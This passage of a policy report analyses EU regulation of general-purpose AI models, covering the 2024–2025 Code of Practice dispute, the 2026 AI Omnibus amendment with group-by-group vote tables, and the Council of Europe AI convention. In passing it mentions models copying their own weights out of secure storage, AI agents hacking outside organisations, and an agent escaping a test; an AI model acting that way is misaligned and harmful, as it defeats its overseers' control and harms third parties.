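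Timing limited what parties could usefully promise in their manifestos on general-purpose models. Negotiators had settled the duties in December, and the Commission was responsible for enforcing them. A party could press the Commission to be strict or lenient, or call for a revision of the Act, but the Parliament could not start one itself.

A European party also cannot hold its members to a manifesto. Voters choose between national parties, which campaign on their own programmes, so a member who ignores the common manifesto risks little as long as their national party does not object. Hahn was a vice-president of ALDE, the European liberal party, but abstained on the AI Act, which the Renew group celebrated as its own achievement. Renew also includes parties outside ALDE, such as Macron's Renaissance, so an ALDE manifesto never covered the whole group.

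The March vote gives a rough idea of how reliably each group's members would follow a common promise. Among the Socialists, 129 of the 130 members who voted took the same side, so a position the group has agreed on is likely to hold. In the European Conservatives and Reformists, 64 percent voted the same way. In Identity and Democracy, all 17 members from National Rally voted in favour and all nine from Alternative for Germany abstained, so no joint text could have predicted how both parties voted.

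Two right-wing groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, formed in July 2024, after the election, so neither had put a common manifesto to voters. The Left group gained Italy's Five Star Movement after the election. The party's five members had belonged to no group in March, and all had abstained on the AI Act.

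## The dispute over the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

After the June 2024 election, the dispute over obligations on general-purpose AI models moved to the Code of Practice. The Code turns the general terms of Articles 53 and 55 into working rules, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

Following the Code is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, though it is not conclusive proof. The Code's drafters therefore had a lot of power over how strict the law would be. If they left out a risk, companies would still have a legal duty to assess it, but few would do more than the Code required.

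### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with models that carry systemic risk. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament.

About 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting process, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They presented their work to national experts twice in late 2024 and to a working group of the Parliament's two lead committees on 11 December.

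The Parliament could comment at such meetings but had no formal say. Member state governments had a formal say through the AI Board, which represents them and assesses with the Commission whether the Code is adequate.

Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, Torchio and Goodger (2025) cite a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access. They add that experts in the working groups noticed a distinct lack of transparency from around the third draft. Some special access is hard to avoid because developers know most about how to test their models, but it gave them chances to object that other participants did not have.

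### What the safety and security chapter requires

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to respect rights holders' opt-outs. The third applies only to models with systemic risk. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments. The main steps for a company that signs are these:

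1. Write a safety framework that sorts risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each tier.
2. Identify the risks of the particular model, test it with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and continue to develop, release or use the model only if they are.
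4. Protect the model's weights from insiders and outside attackers, including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
5. Give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and usually update it every six months if the model is among the company's most capable.
6. Report serious incidents within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

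The five-day deadline also covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

These rules settle much of what Article 55 leaves open, such as how often to test. They also require companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its decision to the AI Office, which has no fixed limit to compare it with.

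Torchio and Goodger object mainly that regulators receive the full report only when the model goes on sale, which may be too late to prevent harm. They also regret that the drafters removed protections for whistleblowers. The final text mentions non-retaliation only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture.

In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs said they had written the rules for about five to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider updating the threshold, so as to reserve the demanding rules for the most advanced models. France had also wanted the Commission to consider an update in early 2024, but it hoped to spare European developers.

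### How fundamental rights became optional

The fiercest dispute was over which risks every provider had to assess. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the first draft, published in November 2024, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Manipulation included disinformation that threatens democratic values, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

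The second draft, of December 2024, introduced a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration". Torchio and Goodger say it made considering discrimination optional, but Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, reports that discrimination was still classed as a systemic risk at that stage. Meyer's account fits better with the chairs' notes on the third draft, where they say that this draft narrowed the main list.

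| Version | Discrimination | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, including disinformation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk | Election interference a systemic risk |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Optional, except for harmful manipulation |
| Final text, July 2025 | Providers must consider it, and assess it fully if they find it systemic | The same, but providers must always assess harmful manipulation |

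The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept four compulsory risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved non-discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and democratic processes to a list "for potential consideration".

The chairs' legal reason was that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and an old or small model can also discriminate. The chairs also wrote that other laws, including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with some of these risks.

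*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights organisation CDT, answers both points. The Act's definition also names fundamental rights, and the Act's preamble lists harmful bias as an example. A flaw in a model that thousands of products rely on does more harm than the same flaw in a single product. The other laws have gaps. The platform law's risk assessments bind only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Act's high-risk rules mostly apply to companies that cannot change the underlying model.

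CDT also cites research that found larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. This finding is the best reply to the chairs because it links discrimination to a model's capabilities. But it covers only one kind of bias, and the chairs' reading of the definition was at least defensible.

### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Meyer published the letter in full. The signatories were:

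- **Socialists:** Brando Benifei and Petar Vitanov
- **European People's Party:** Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune
- **Renew:** Svenja Hahn
- **Greens:** Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky
- **Council:** Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for Spain's Socialist-led government

Clune and Vitanov had left the Parliament by then, so only five of the eight were sitting members.

They wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and called it "dangerous, undemocratic". They argued that the chairs had confused which models the Act covers with which risks a provider must assess. On their reading, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the Act covers it, and the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and society. A provider would therefore have to test a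 frontier model for election manipulation even if weaker models could manipulate voters too. They asked Virkkunen to reject, if necessary, any Code that did not reflect these principles.

Some signatories went further in public. Van Sparrentak said that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary", according to Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025). Benifei told Meyer that he saw US pressure behind the changes and that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. As well as objecting on fundamental rights, he had told the internal market committee in February of "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

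Voss and Hahn are the most surprising signatories, because Voss had called the Parliament's 2023 text unbalanced and often driven by fear, and Hahn had abstained on the final law. Both now asked for a stricter Code than the chairs had proposed. They may have cared less about discrimination than about the Parliament's authority, since the letter cites court rulings that only the legislature may settle the essential rules of a law. Virkkunen, who received the letter, came from the European People's Party, as did Voss.

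Other groups also sent letters. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material. In February, authors and performers had complained that the second draft ignored their comments, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025). There is no sign of a comparable letter from members of the Parliament asking for a looser Code.

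### What the negotiators won

Benifei told Meyer that he and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter, and that he thought the experts had considered their points. The final text of 10 July 2025 partly met the letter's demands. It requires providers to consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when they compile their list of possible systemic risks, whereas the third draft had only suggested this.

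But the chairs kept their narrow reading of the law. A provider has to ask whether each risk on its list is specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. If it concludes that its model's bias fails this test, it does not have to carry out a full assessment. It must still describe to the AI Office how it identified the risks, so the Office can at least question the decision.

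Providers must still treat four risks as systemic in every case, as the American research centre CSET also notes. Torchio and Goodger write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, but this overstates the change. They are right that the gap between the two groups of risks narrowed, but a provider can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk, which it cannot do for cyberattacks.

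### The calls to pause the Act

While the negotiators tried to strengthen the Code, others wanted to delay the Act itself. Ulf Kristersson of Sweden was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). His Moderate Party belongs to the European People's Party.

Kristersson told the Swedish parliament in June 2025 that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* He did not exempt the duties on general-purpose models, which were due to start about five weeks later. But his reason applied mainly to high-risk systems, for which the European standards bodies had not finished writing standards. The Code was supposed to serve as a standard for general-purpose models, but the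 chairs had missed its legal deadline of 2 May.

Polish and Czech officials were also open to a delay, according to VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out*. Poland's prime minister came from the European People's Party and Czechia's from the European Conservatives and Reformists, though the officials may have belonged to other parties in their governing coalitions. It is unclear whether they were open to delaying the obligations on general-purpose AI models.

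Businesses aimed at the model duties more directly:

- A group of European technology executives, founders and investors wanted a pause until there was legal clarity and cited the delays to the Code, reports MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting their letter shortly after Kristersson's call, according to BeBeez.
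- CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, said that critical parts of the Act were still missing just weeks before the rules applied, according to the American radio station KFGO.
- More than 45 companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on key provisions while standards and guidance matured, according to Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act*.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July, so developers could no longer argue that they had no guidance, and the model duties took effect on 2 August as planned. The standards for high-risk systems were still missing, and in November the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules (Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI*, 2025). The Code protected fundamental rights less than its critics in the Parliament wanted, but it probably helped to prevent a similar delay to the model duties.

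### What the letters reveal about coalitions

The March letter is much more specific than a vote on the whole AI Act, and it shows that negotiators from the Greens to the European People's Party agreed on a demanding interpretation of Article 55. It is also better evidence of Hahn's position than her abstention a year earlier.

But only five of Parliament's 720 sitting members signed the letter, and their groups were not obliged to agree with them. All five were defending a deal they had helped make. Members who arrived in 2024 had no part in making it, and the letter does not show how they would vote.

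The missing signatures are also hard to interpret. Kosma Złotowski of the European Conservatives and Reformists signed the negotiators' April 2023 letter on powerful AI but not this one, and nobody from The Left or the nationalist right signed either. They may have disagreed, or nobody may have asked them to sign. A roll-call vote would have shown whether each of them voted for, voted against, abstained or was absent.

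A small coalition could still have influence because the Code was unfinished and its drafters could change it without a vote. That also makes the gains fragile, since the AI Office can encourage a revision and the signatories of the March letter would have no vote on it.

### Which companies signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against binding rules in 2023. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

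The Commission promised companies that signed the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation and that Europe was heading in the wrong direction. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. All three companies still have to obey the Act for any general-purpose models they offer in the EU. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that companies that did not follow the Code might face closer scrutiny.

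## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, the Commission responded to the calls for a pause by proposing the AI Omnibus. The duties on general-purpose AI models had applied for less than four months, and this was the first opportunity to weaken them by law. The Parliament and the governments added measures the Commission had not proposed, such as a ban on "nudification" apps, but did not change the model duties.

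That is somewhat encouraging for supporters of the duties on general-purpose AI models, but the duties faced little challenge. The Commission did not propose lightening them, and few members of the Parliament seem to have tried to.

### From the proposal to the final law

The Commission mainly wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems because the European standards bodies were late. Under its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025), these rules would have started once the Commission judged that standards and guidance were ready, or on fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. The proposal also aimed to centralise oversight of many products built on general-purpose models in the AI Office. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes the wider purpose as solving problems with the Act's implementation and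 lightening the regulatory burden.

Arba Kokalari of the European People's Party and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, led the Parliament's work as co-rapporteurs. Kokalari belongs to Sweden's Moderate Party, whose leader, Ulf Kristersson, had been the first head of government to call for a pause. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* reports that the co-rapporteurs' first draft made only minor changes to the proposal and that the governments had already cut the proposal back severely.

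The governments were uneasy about the proposal but disagreed on what was wrong with it. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes a split over AI literacy, the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted governments and the Commission to take over at least part of this duty, while France, Spain, Belgium and Malta wanted companies to keep it. The duty is small, but France's position shows that it did not want to loosen every part of the Act, even though it had fought hardest against binding rules for models in 2023.

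The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to MediaLaws' *The EU Parliament Plenary adopts text to amend the Digital Omnibus*. The two positions were close from the start. Agence Europe's *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act* reports that the Parliament's negotiators followed the Council on the timetable for high-risk systems and in adding a ban on sexual deepfakes.

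| Issue | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Parliament's position, March 2026 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
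| Watermarks, for systems already on sale | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Nudification apps | No ban | Ban | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material |
| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take steps | Companies must take steps, but need not guarantee any particular level |

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply. The approaching start date of those rules gave negotiators a strong reason not to open further disputes.

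The amendment delays the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delays to late standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities. Neither problem affected the duties on general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice was in place and the Commission was the sole enforcer, so the same arguments were hard to use against Article 55.

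### What changed for general-purpose models

The amending law changes Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act but keeps the 2024 wording of Articles 51 to 55, which classify general-purpose AI models and set out their providers' duties. It also leaves unchanged the definition of a general-purpose AI model, the Commission's powers to investigate model providers, the fines those providers risk, and the August 2027 deadline for older models.

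The amendment made the Commission solely responsible for assessing whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission previously shared that decision with the governments' AI Board, and must now take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It also lost its power to give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. According to the preamble, such approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

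This changes little for companies that have signed the Code, since they can still rely on it if the Commission considers it adequate. But governments now have less influence over future revisions, and the Parliament gained none. If the Commission wanted a looser Code, the Board could object but could not stop it.

The Commission also keeps its power to change the compute threshold for systemic risk, and the amended Article 97 repeats the conditions on that power. The Parliament or the Council has three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by three more months. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it at any time.

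Two smaller changes concern models directly. The first allows companies that provide AI models to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to do this. The change could help a developer that wants to assess discrimination under the Code, but the law specifies that it does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

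The other change could help firms that build on someone else's model. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. The amended article explicitly includes suppliers of AI models, and a new provision allows fines for violating the article. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a firm whose recruitment tool inherits a bias from the underlying model will have a stronger legal basis to demand help from the model's developer.

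Article 25 exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A firm that builds on a small open model may therefore be entitled to information that Article 53 does not require the developer to provide. It is unclear how this would work in practice, since the developer of an open model often does not know who has downloaded it.

### The AI Office's control over products

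The amendment's largest effect on general-purpose AI is to change who supervises the products built on the models. Under the new Article 75, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against a product when the same company or corporate group developed both the product and the model behind it. OpenAI, for example, now deals with the AI Office over both ChatGPT and the model that powers it. National authorities still supervise a recruitment tool that another firm builds on an OpenAI model.

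The AI Office's exclusive competence has exceptions for AI in products such as toys and medical devices, for critical infrastructure and the courts, and for some systems from the police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Office is also responsible for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

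To enforce them, the AI Office can:

- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff;
- seal offices and files during an inspection;
- make a company's promises to improve legally binding;
- impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million.

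These powers cover products, not the models themselves, for which the Commission still has only the powers in the original Act. The separation may matter less in practice, because the law lets the AI Office use what it collects in these investigations for any purpose of the AI Act, which appears to include enforcing Article 55. If inspectors examining a chatbot found that its developer had hidden a serious incident, the AI Office could probably use that evidence in a case about the model.

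A national authority that suspects a violation by one of these products can only ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has four months to reply. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, its March position would have let national authorities act against AI on large platforms if the Commission had not opened a case. The final law dropped this safeguard.

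The law also requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but sets no budget or number of staff. With more products to supervise, the Office could have less time for models. Whether it does will depend largely on EU budget negotiations that have little to do with AI.

### Watermarks and the ban on nudification apps

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a form that machines can detect. This duty applies to AI systems, including general-purpose ones, and is separate from the duties on models. Systems that came onto the market after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once. For older systems, the Commission proposed a grace period of six months and the Parliament three. They settled on four, so the period ended on 2 December 2026. On this point, the Parliament took the stricter position and got most of the reduction it wanted.

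The ban on nudification apps started on the same day. It was a reaction to a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban covers systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material.

Apps designed for this purpose are banned outright. A general image generator is illegal if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it this way without significant technical changes. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse such requests, and filtering its output. Although the ban applies to products, companies that make their own models may therefore have to change how they train them. Fines for breaking the ban can reach 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more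 than twice the maximum for breaking Article 55.

The ban had supporters far to the right. In March, the Patriots for Europe proposed their own ban on AI systems that manipulate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by the European transport-technology association ERTICO. Assita Kanko, a Belgian negotiator for the European Conservatives and Reformists, called the ban "a small step for businesses and a giant step for women". Parties that complain about AI regulation in general can still support a strict rule against a harm that voters easily understand. The dangers covered by Article 55, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, are more abstract to most voters.

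### How support fell between March and June

The Parliament voted on the Omnibus four times, twice in the committees for the internal market and civil liberties and twice in plenary:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees on the negotiating position, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Plenary on the negotiating position, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Committees on the deal with the Council, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 |
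| Plenary on the deal with the Council, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The committee figures come from two Agence Europe articles, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

Between the two plenary votes, support fell by 146, but opposition rose by only 12. Almost all of the lost support turned into abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the June result:

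| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |
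| Total | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The three groups to the right of the European People's Party supplied 135 of the 174 abstentions. Most of their members had probably voted in favour in March, when only 68 members of the whole Parliament voted against or abstained. The European People's Party, the Socialists and Renew together cast 338 votes in favour and did not need support from the groups to their right. The law would have passed by 423 to 231 even if every abstaining member had voted against it.

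The right-wing groups' main complaint was that the law did too little for companies. In the debate on 15 June, Piotr Müller, from Poland's Law and Justice, said the European Conservatives and Reformists would abstain because the law did not do enough to simplify the rules and support AI development. Speakers for the Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations also thought the simplification did not go far enough. Renew agreed, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, but 57 of its 68 members who took part in the vote supported the law and none voted against it.

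In March the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) had made the same complaint but still voted in favour. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Müller called the committee text "a step forward, but only a partial one" and promised to push for more.

The final law gave companies less than the Parliament's March position, which would have allowed lighter AI rules for many products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, toys and radio equipment. The final law exempts only machinery from most of the Act, and machinery must instead meet equivalent requirements in its own safety law. For other products, the Commission may reduce overlapping duties only where another law gives at least the same protection.

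The final law also gave the Commission more power. The deal removed the national authorities' right to step in over large platforms, which gave the right-wing groups another reason to withhold support. Müller complained of the Commission "drawing further competences away from the Member States", as quoted by the ECR Group. This objection also matters for the model duties because the AI Office enforces them too, but he criticised the expansion of its powers and did not ask for Article 55 to be weakened.

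The kind of vote probably mattered too. In March a party could support the text and hope to improve it in the negotiations. In June it could only accept or reject the result, and abstaining let it distance itself from the law without voting against the ban on nudification apps or the delays for businesses. Only 13 percent of the members voting abstained in committee on 2 June, compared with 27 percent in the plenary two weeks later, which suggests that some of the right decided to abstain only after the committee vote.

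Speakers for the Greens and The Left criticised the Omnibus, saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and that the AI Act did not need reopening, though they welcomed the nudification ban. Most Greens then voted for the compromise, while three quarters of The Left's voting members opposed it. The Left's votes against the Omnibus in June do not indicate opposition to the duties on general-purpose models, because rejecting it would have kept the original Act in force, including those duties.

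The two co-rapporteurs also described the law differently. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that the Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara stressed "preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament. These descriptions were compatible only because the law delayed some rules and left others, including the duties on general-purpose AI models, unchanged. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian who negotiated for the Socialists, wanted Europe to combine competitiveness with the protection of fundamental rights, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports.

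### The amendments that never came to a vote

Before the final vote, the Patriots for Europe tried to stop the plenary from voting on the deal as a whole. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) explains that a group may ask the plenary to vote on individual amendments instead. If the motion had passed, members would have voted on three amendments from the Patriots and 11 from the European Conservatives and Reformists. Press reports describe the motion less precisely, as an attempt to reject the agreement.

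The motion failed by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Since 174 members of the three groups on the right took part in the final vote that day, the Patriots apparently did not win over all of them. The result also prevented a roll call on a single provision, which would have been the most informative vote on the parties' positions.

Müller, Stefano Cavedagna (Brothers of Italy) and Kosma Złotowski tabled their group's first amendment, *Amendement 122*. Złotowski had already negotiated for the group in 2023.

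*European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* (Pisonero Hernández) describes two notable proposals from the group. One would have changed Article 6 so that a system counted as high-risk only if it had a genuine safety function. This proposal did not concern the obligations on general-purpose AI models. The other would have specified in Article 2 that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they reach the market.

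This second proposal could have weakened the model duties, although it did not name them. It would have changed little if it had only repeated the Act's existing exclusion for such work. But if it had also removed the exception for real-world testing, it would have strengthened the position of OpenAI and Anthropic when the EU began investigating their agents a few months later. It would also have made Article 55's requirement to assess risks from a model's "development" harder to apply.

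Pisonero Hernández mentions only the most notable of the 11 amendments, so another one may have concerned the chapter on models. But an attempt to delete Article 55 or make it voluntary would probably have been notable enough to mention.

According to ERTICO, the Patriots and the European Conservatives and Reformists both proposed amendments in March to delay the rules for high-risk uses until August 2028, eight months later than in the Parliament's position. The Conservatives and Reformists also wanted to exempt low-risk AI that companies use internally. Europe of Sovereign Nations and The Left tabled amendments on the use of sensitive data to correct bias. None of these proposals would have reduced the duties of model providers under Article 53 or 55.

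The European Conservatives and Reformists proposed that the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers, which would have made the supervision of model companies more transparent. The committees rejected the proposal, a decision Müller called "disappointing". The year before, critics of the Code of Practice, most of them from the left, had complained about industry's privileged access to its drafters. On this narrow subject, distrust of the Commission led a right-wing group to the same demand as campaigners against corporate lobbying.

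### Why most French members abstained

In the June vote, seven French members voted in favour, nine voted against and 57 abstained. The French abstention rate, 78 percent of those who took part, was the highest among the large countries. Abstention was also high in Italy (44 percent) and Poland (40 percent), which elect many members of the European Conservatives and Reformists, who mostly abstained. But in France, much of the political centre abstained too.

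National Rally, which won 30 of France's 81 seats in 2024, probably accounts for about half of the French abstentions. Joron, a National Rally member, tabled *Enmienda 119* on behalf of the Patriots, the party's group. The party had voted unanimously for the AI Act in March 2024, but the group now thought the simplification too timid.

Szczepanski (2026) reports in *AI Omnibus* that the French delegations from Renew and the Socialists also largely abstained. Each French list won 13 seats, and 11 members of each group abstained, so most of these 22 abstainers were probably French. Szczepanski adds that the French Socialists voted against the text in "the decisive vote on the trilogue agreement". Only four members of the whole Socialist group opposed the law in the final vote, so she may mean the earlier vote on the Patriots' motion.

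The delegations' motives are less clear than their votes. Renew wanted more simplification, and its French members may have wanted it more than their colleagues did. Since 2023, France had resisted rules that could burden its AI industry, and Macron's party is the largest in the delegation. The French Socialists may have abstained for the opposite reason, because they disliked reopening the AI Act at all. The German abstentions of March 2024 had also come from parties that disagreed about what was wrong with the law.

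Concern for Mistral could in principle explain the liberal abstentions, since the Omnibus did not lighten the duties on the company's largest models. But there is no sign that the French members tried to lighten them, and the right-wing amendments that came closest to addressing the model duties did not come from a French party.

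## Treaties, liability and frontier AI in the Parliament of 2026

In March 2026, while negotiations on the AI Omnibus continued, the Parliament approved an international treaty on AI. Over the summer, AI agents hacked outside organisations, and by autumn members were asking for a second, stricter treaty and a law making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. The centre groups agreed much more easily on treaties than on new EU rules.

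### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI opened for signature in 2024. Any state that joins, or the EU if it joins, must:

- keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law;
- assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights;
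- give people enough information to challenge a decision when an AI system has seriously affected their rights, and a way to complain;
- make sure, where appropriate, that people know they are dealing with a machine.

The convention leaves governments a lot of freedom. They can apply its rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead, and they need not apply the convention to national security. The parties report on their progress to a joint conference, which cannot impose fines.

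The convention has no separate rules for general-purpose AI models. It also leaves out research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That exception might cover an agent that escapes from a test and hacks someone, a case the AI Act may not cover.

Joining the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence changes little for the EU, because the AI Act is already stricter in most respects. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes the convention as a way to integrate existing EU policies into an international framework.

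José Cepeda, a Spanish Socialist, and Paulo Cunha, a Portuguese member of the European People's Party, led the Parliament's work on it, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). Members could only accept or reject the treaty as a whole. They accepted it on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* breaks the result down by group:

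| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 116 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| European People's Party | 164 | 0 | 0 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3 | 11 | 63 |
| Patriots for Europe | 0 | 56 | 7 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| No group | 14 | 9 | 3 |
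| Total | 455 | 101 | 74 |

The five groups from The Left to the European People's Party cast 438 votes in favour of the convention and none against. They were less united in the final votes on the AI Act and the Omnibus. The Left mostly opposed the AI Act in 2024 because it found the law too weak, and in June 2026 it mostly opposed the Omnibus, which delayed parts of the Act. The convention added protections and delayed nothing, so The Left had no such reason to oppose it.

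Only three of the 165 members who voted from the three groups further right supported the convention. The roll call does not record their reasons. Nationalist parties tend to distrust international human rights bodies, and one of these bodies produced this treaty, so the vote is weak evidence of what those parties think about testing AI models.

French members backed the convention by 36 votes to 21, with one abstention, and every French Socialist and liberal who took part voted in favour. The French centre therefore had no general objection to binding rules on AI. Much of it abstained on the Omnibus three months later, in June, but those abstentions probably had more to do with the Omnibus itself. On the convention, 22 Italian and 19 Polish members abstained, most of them probably from Brothers of Italy and Law and Justice, the largest parties among the European Conservatives and Reformists.

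### How the summer's incidents changed the argument

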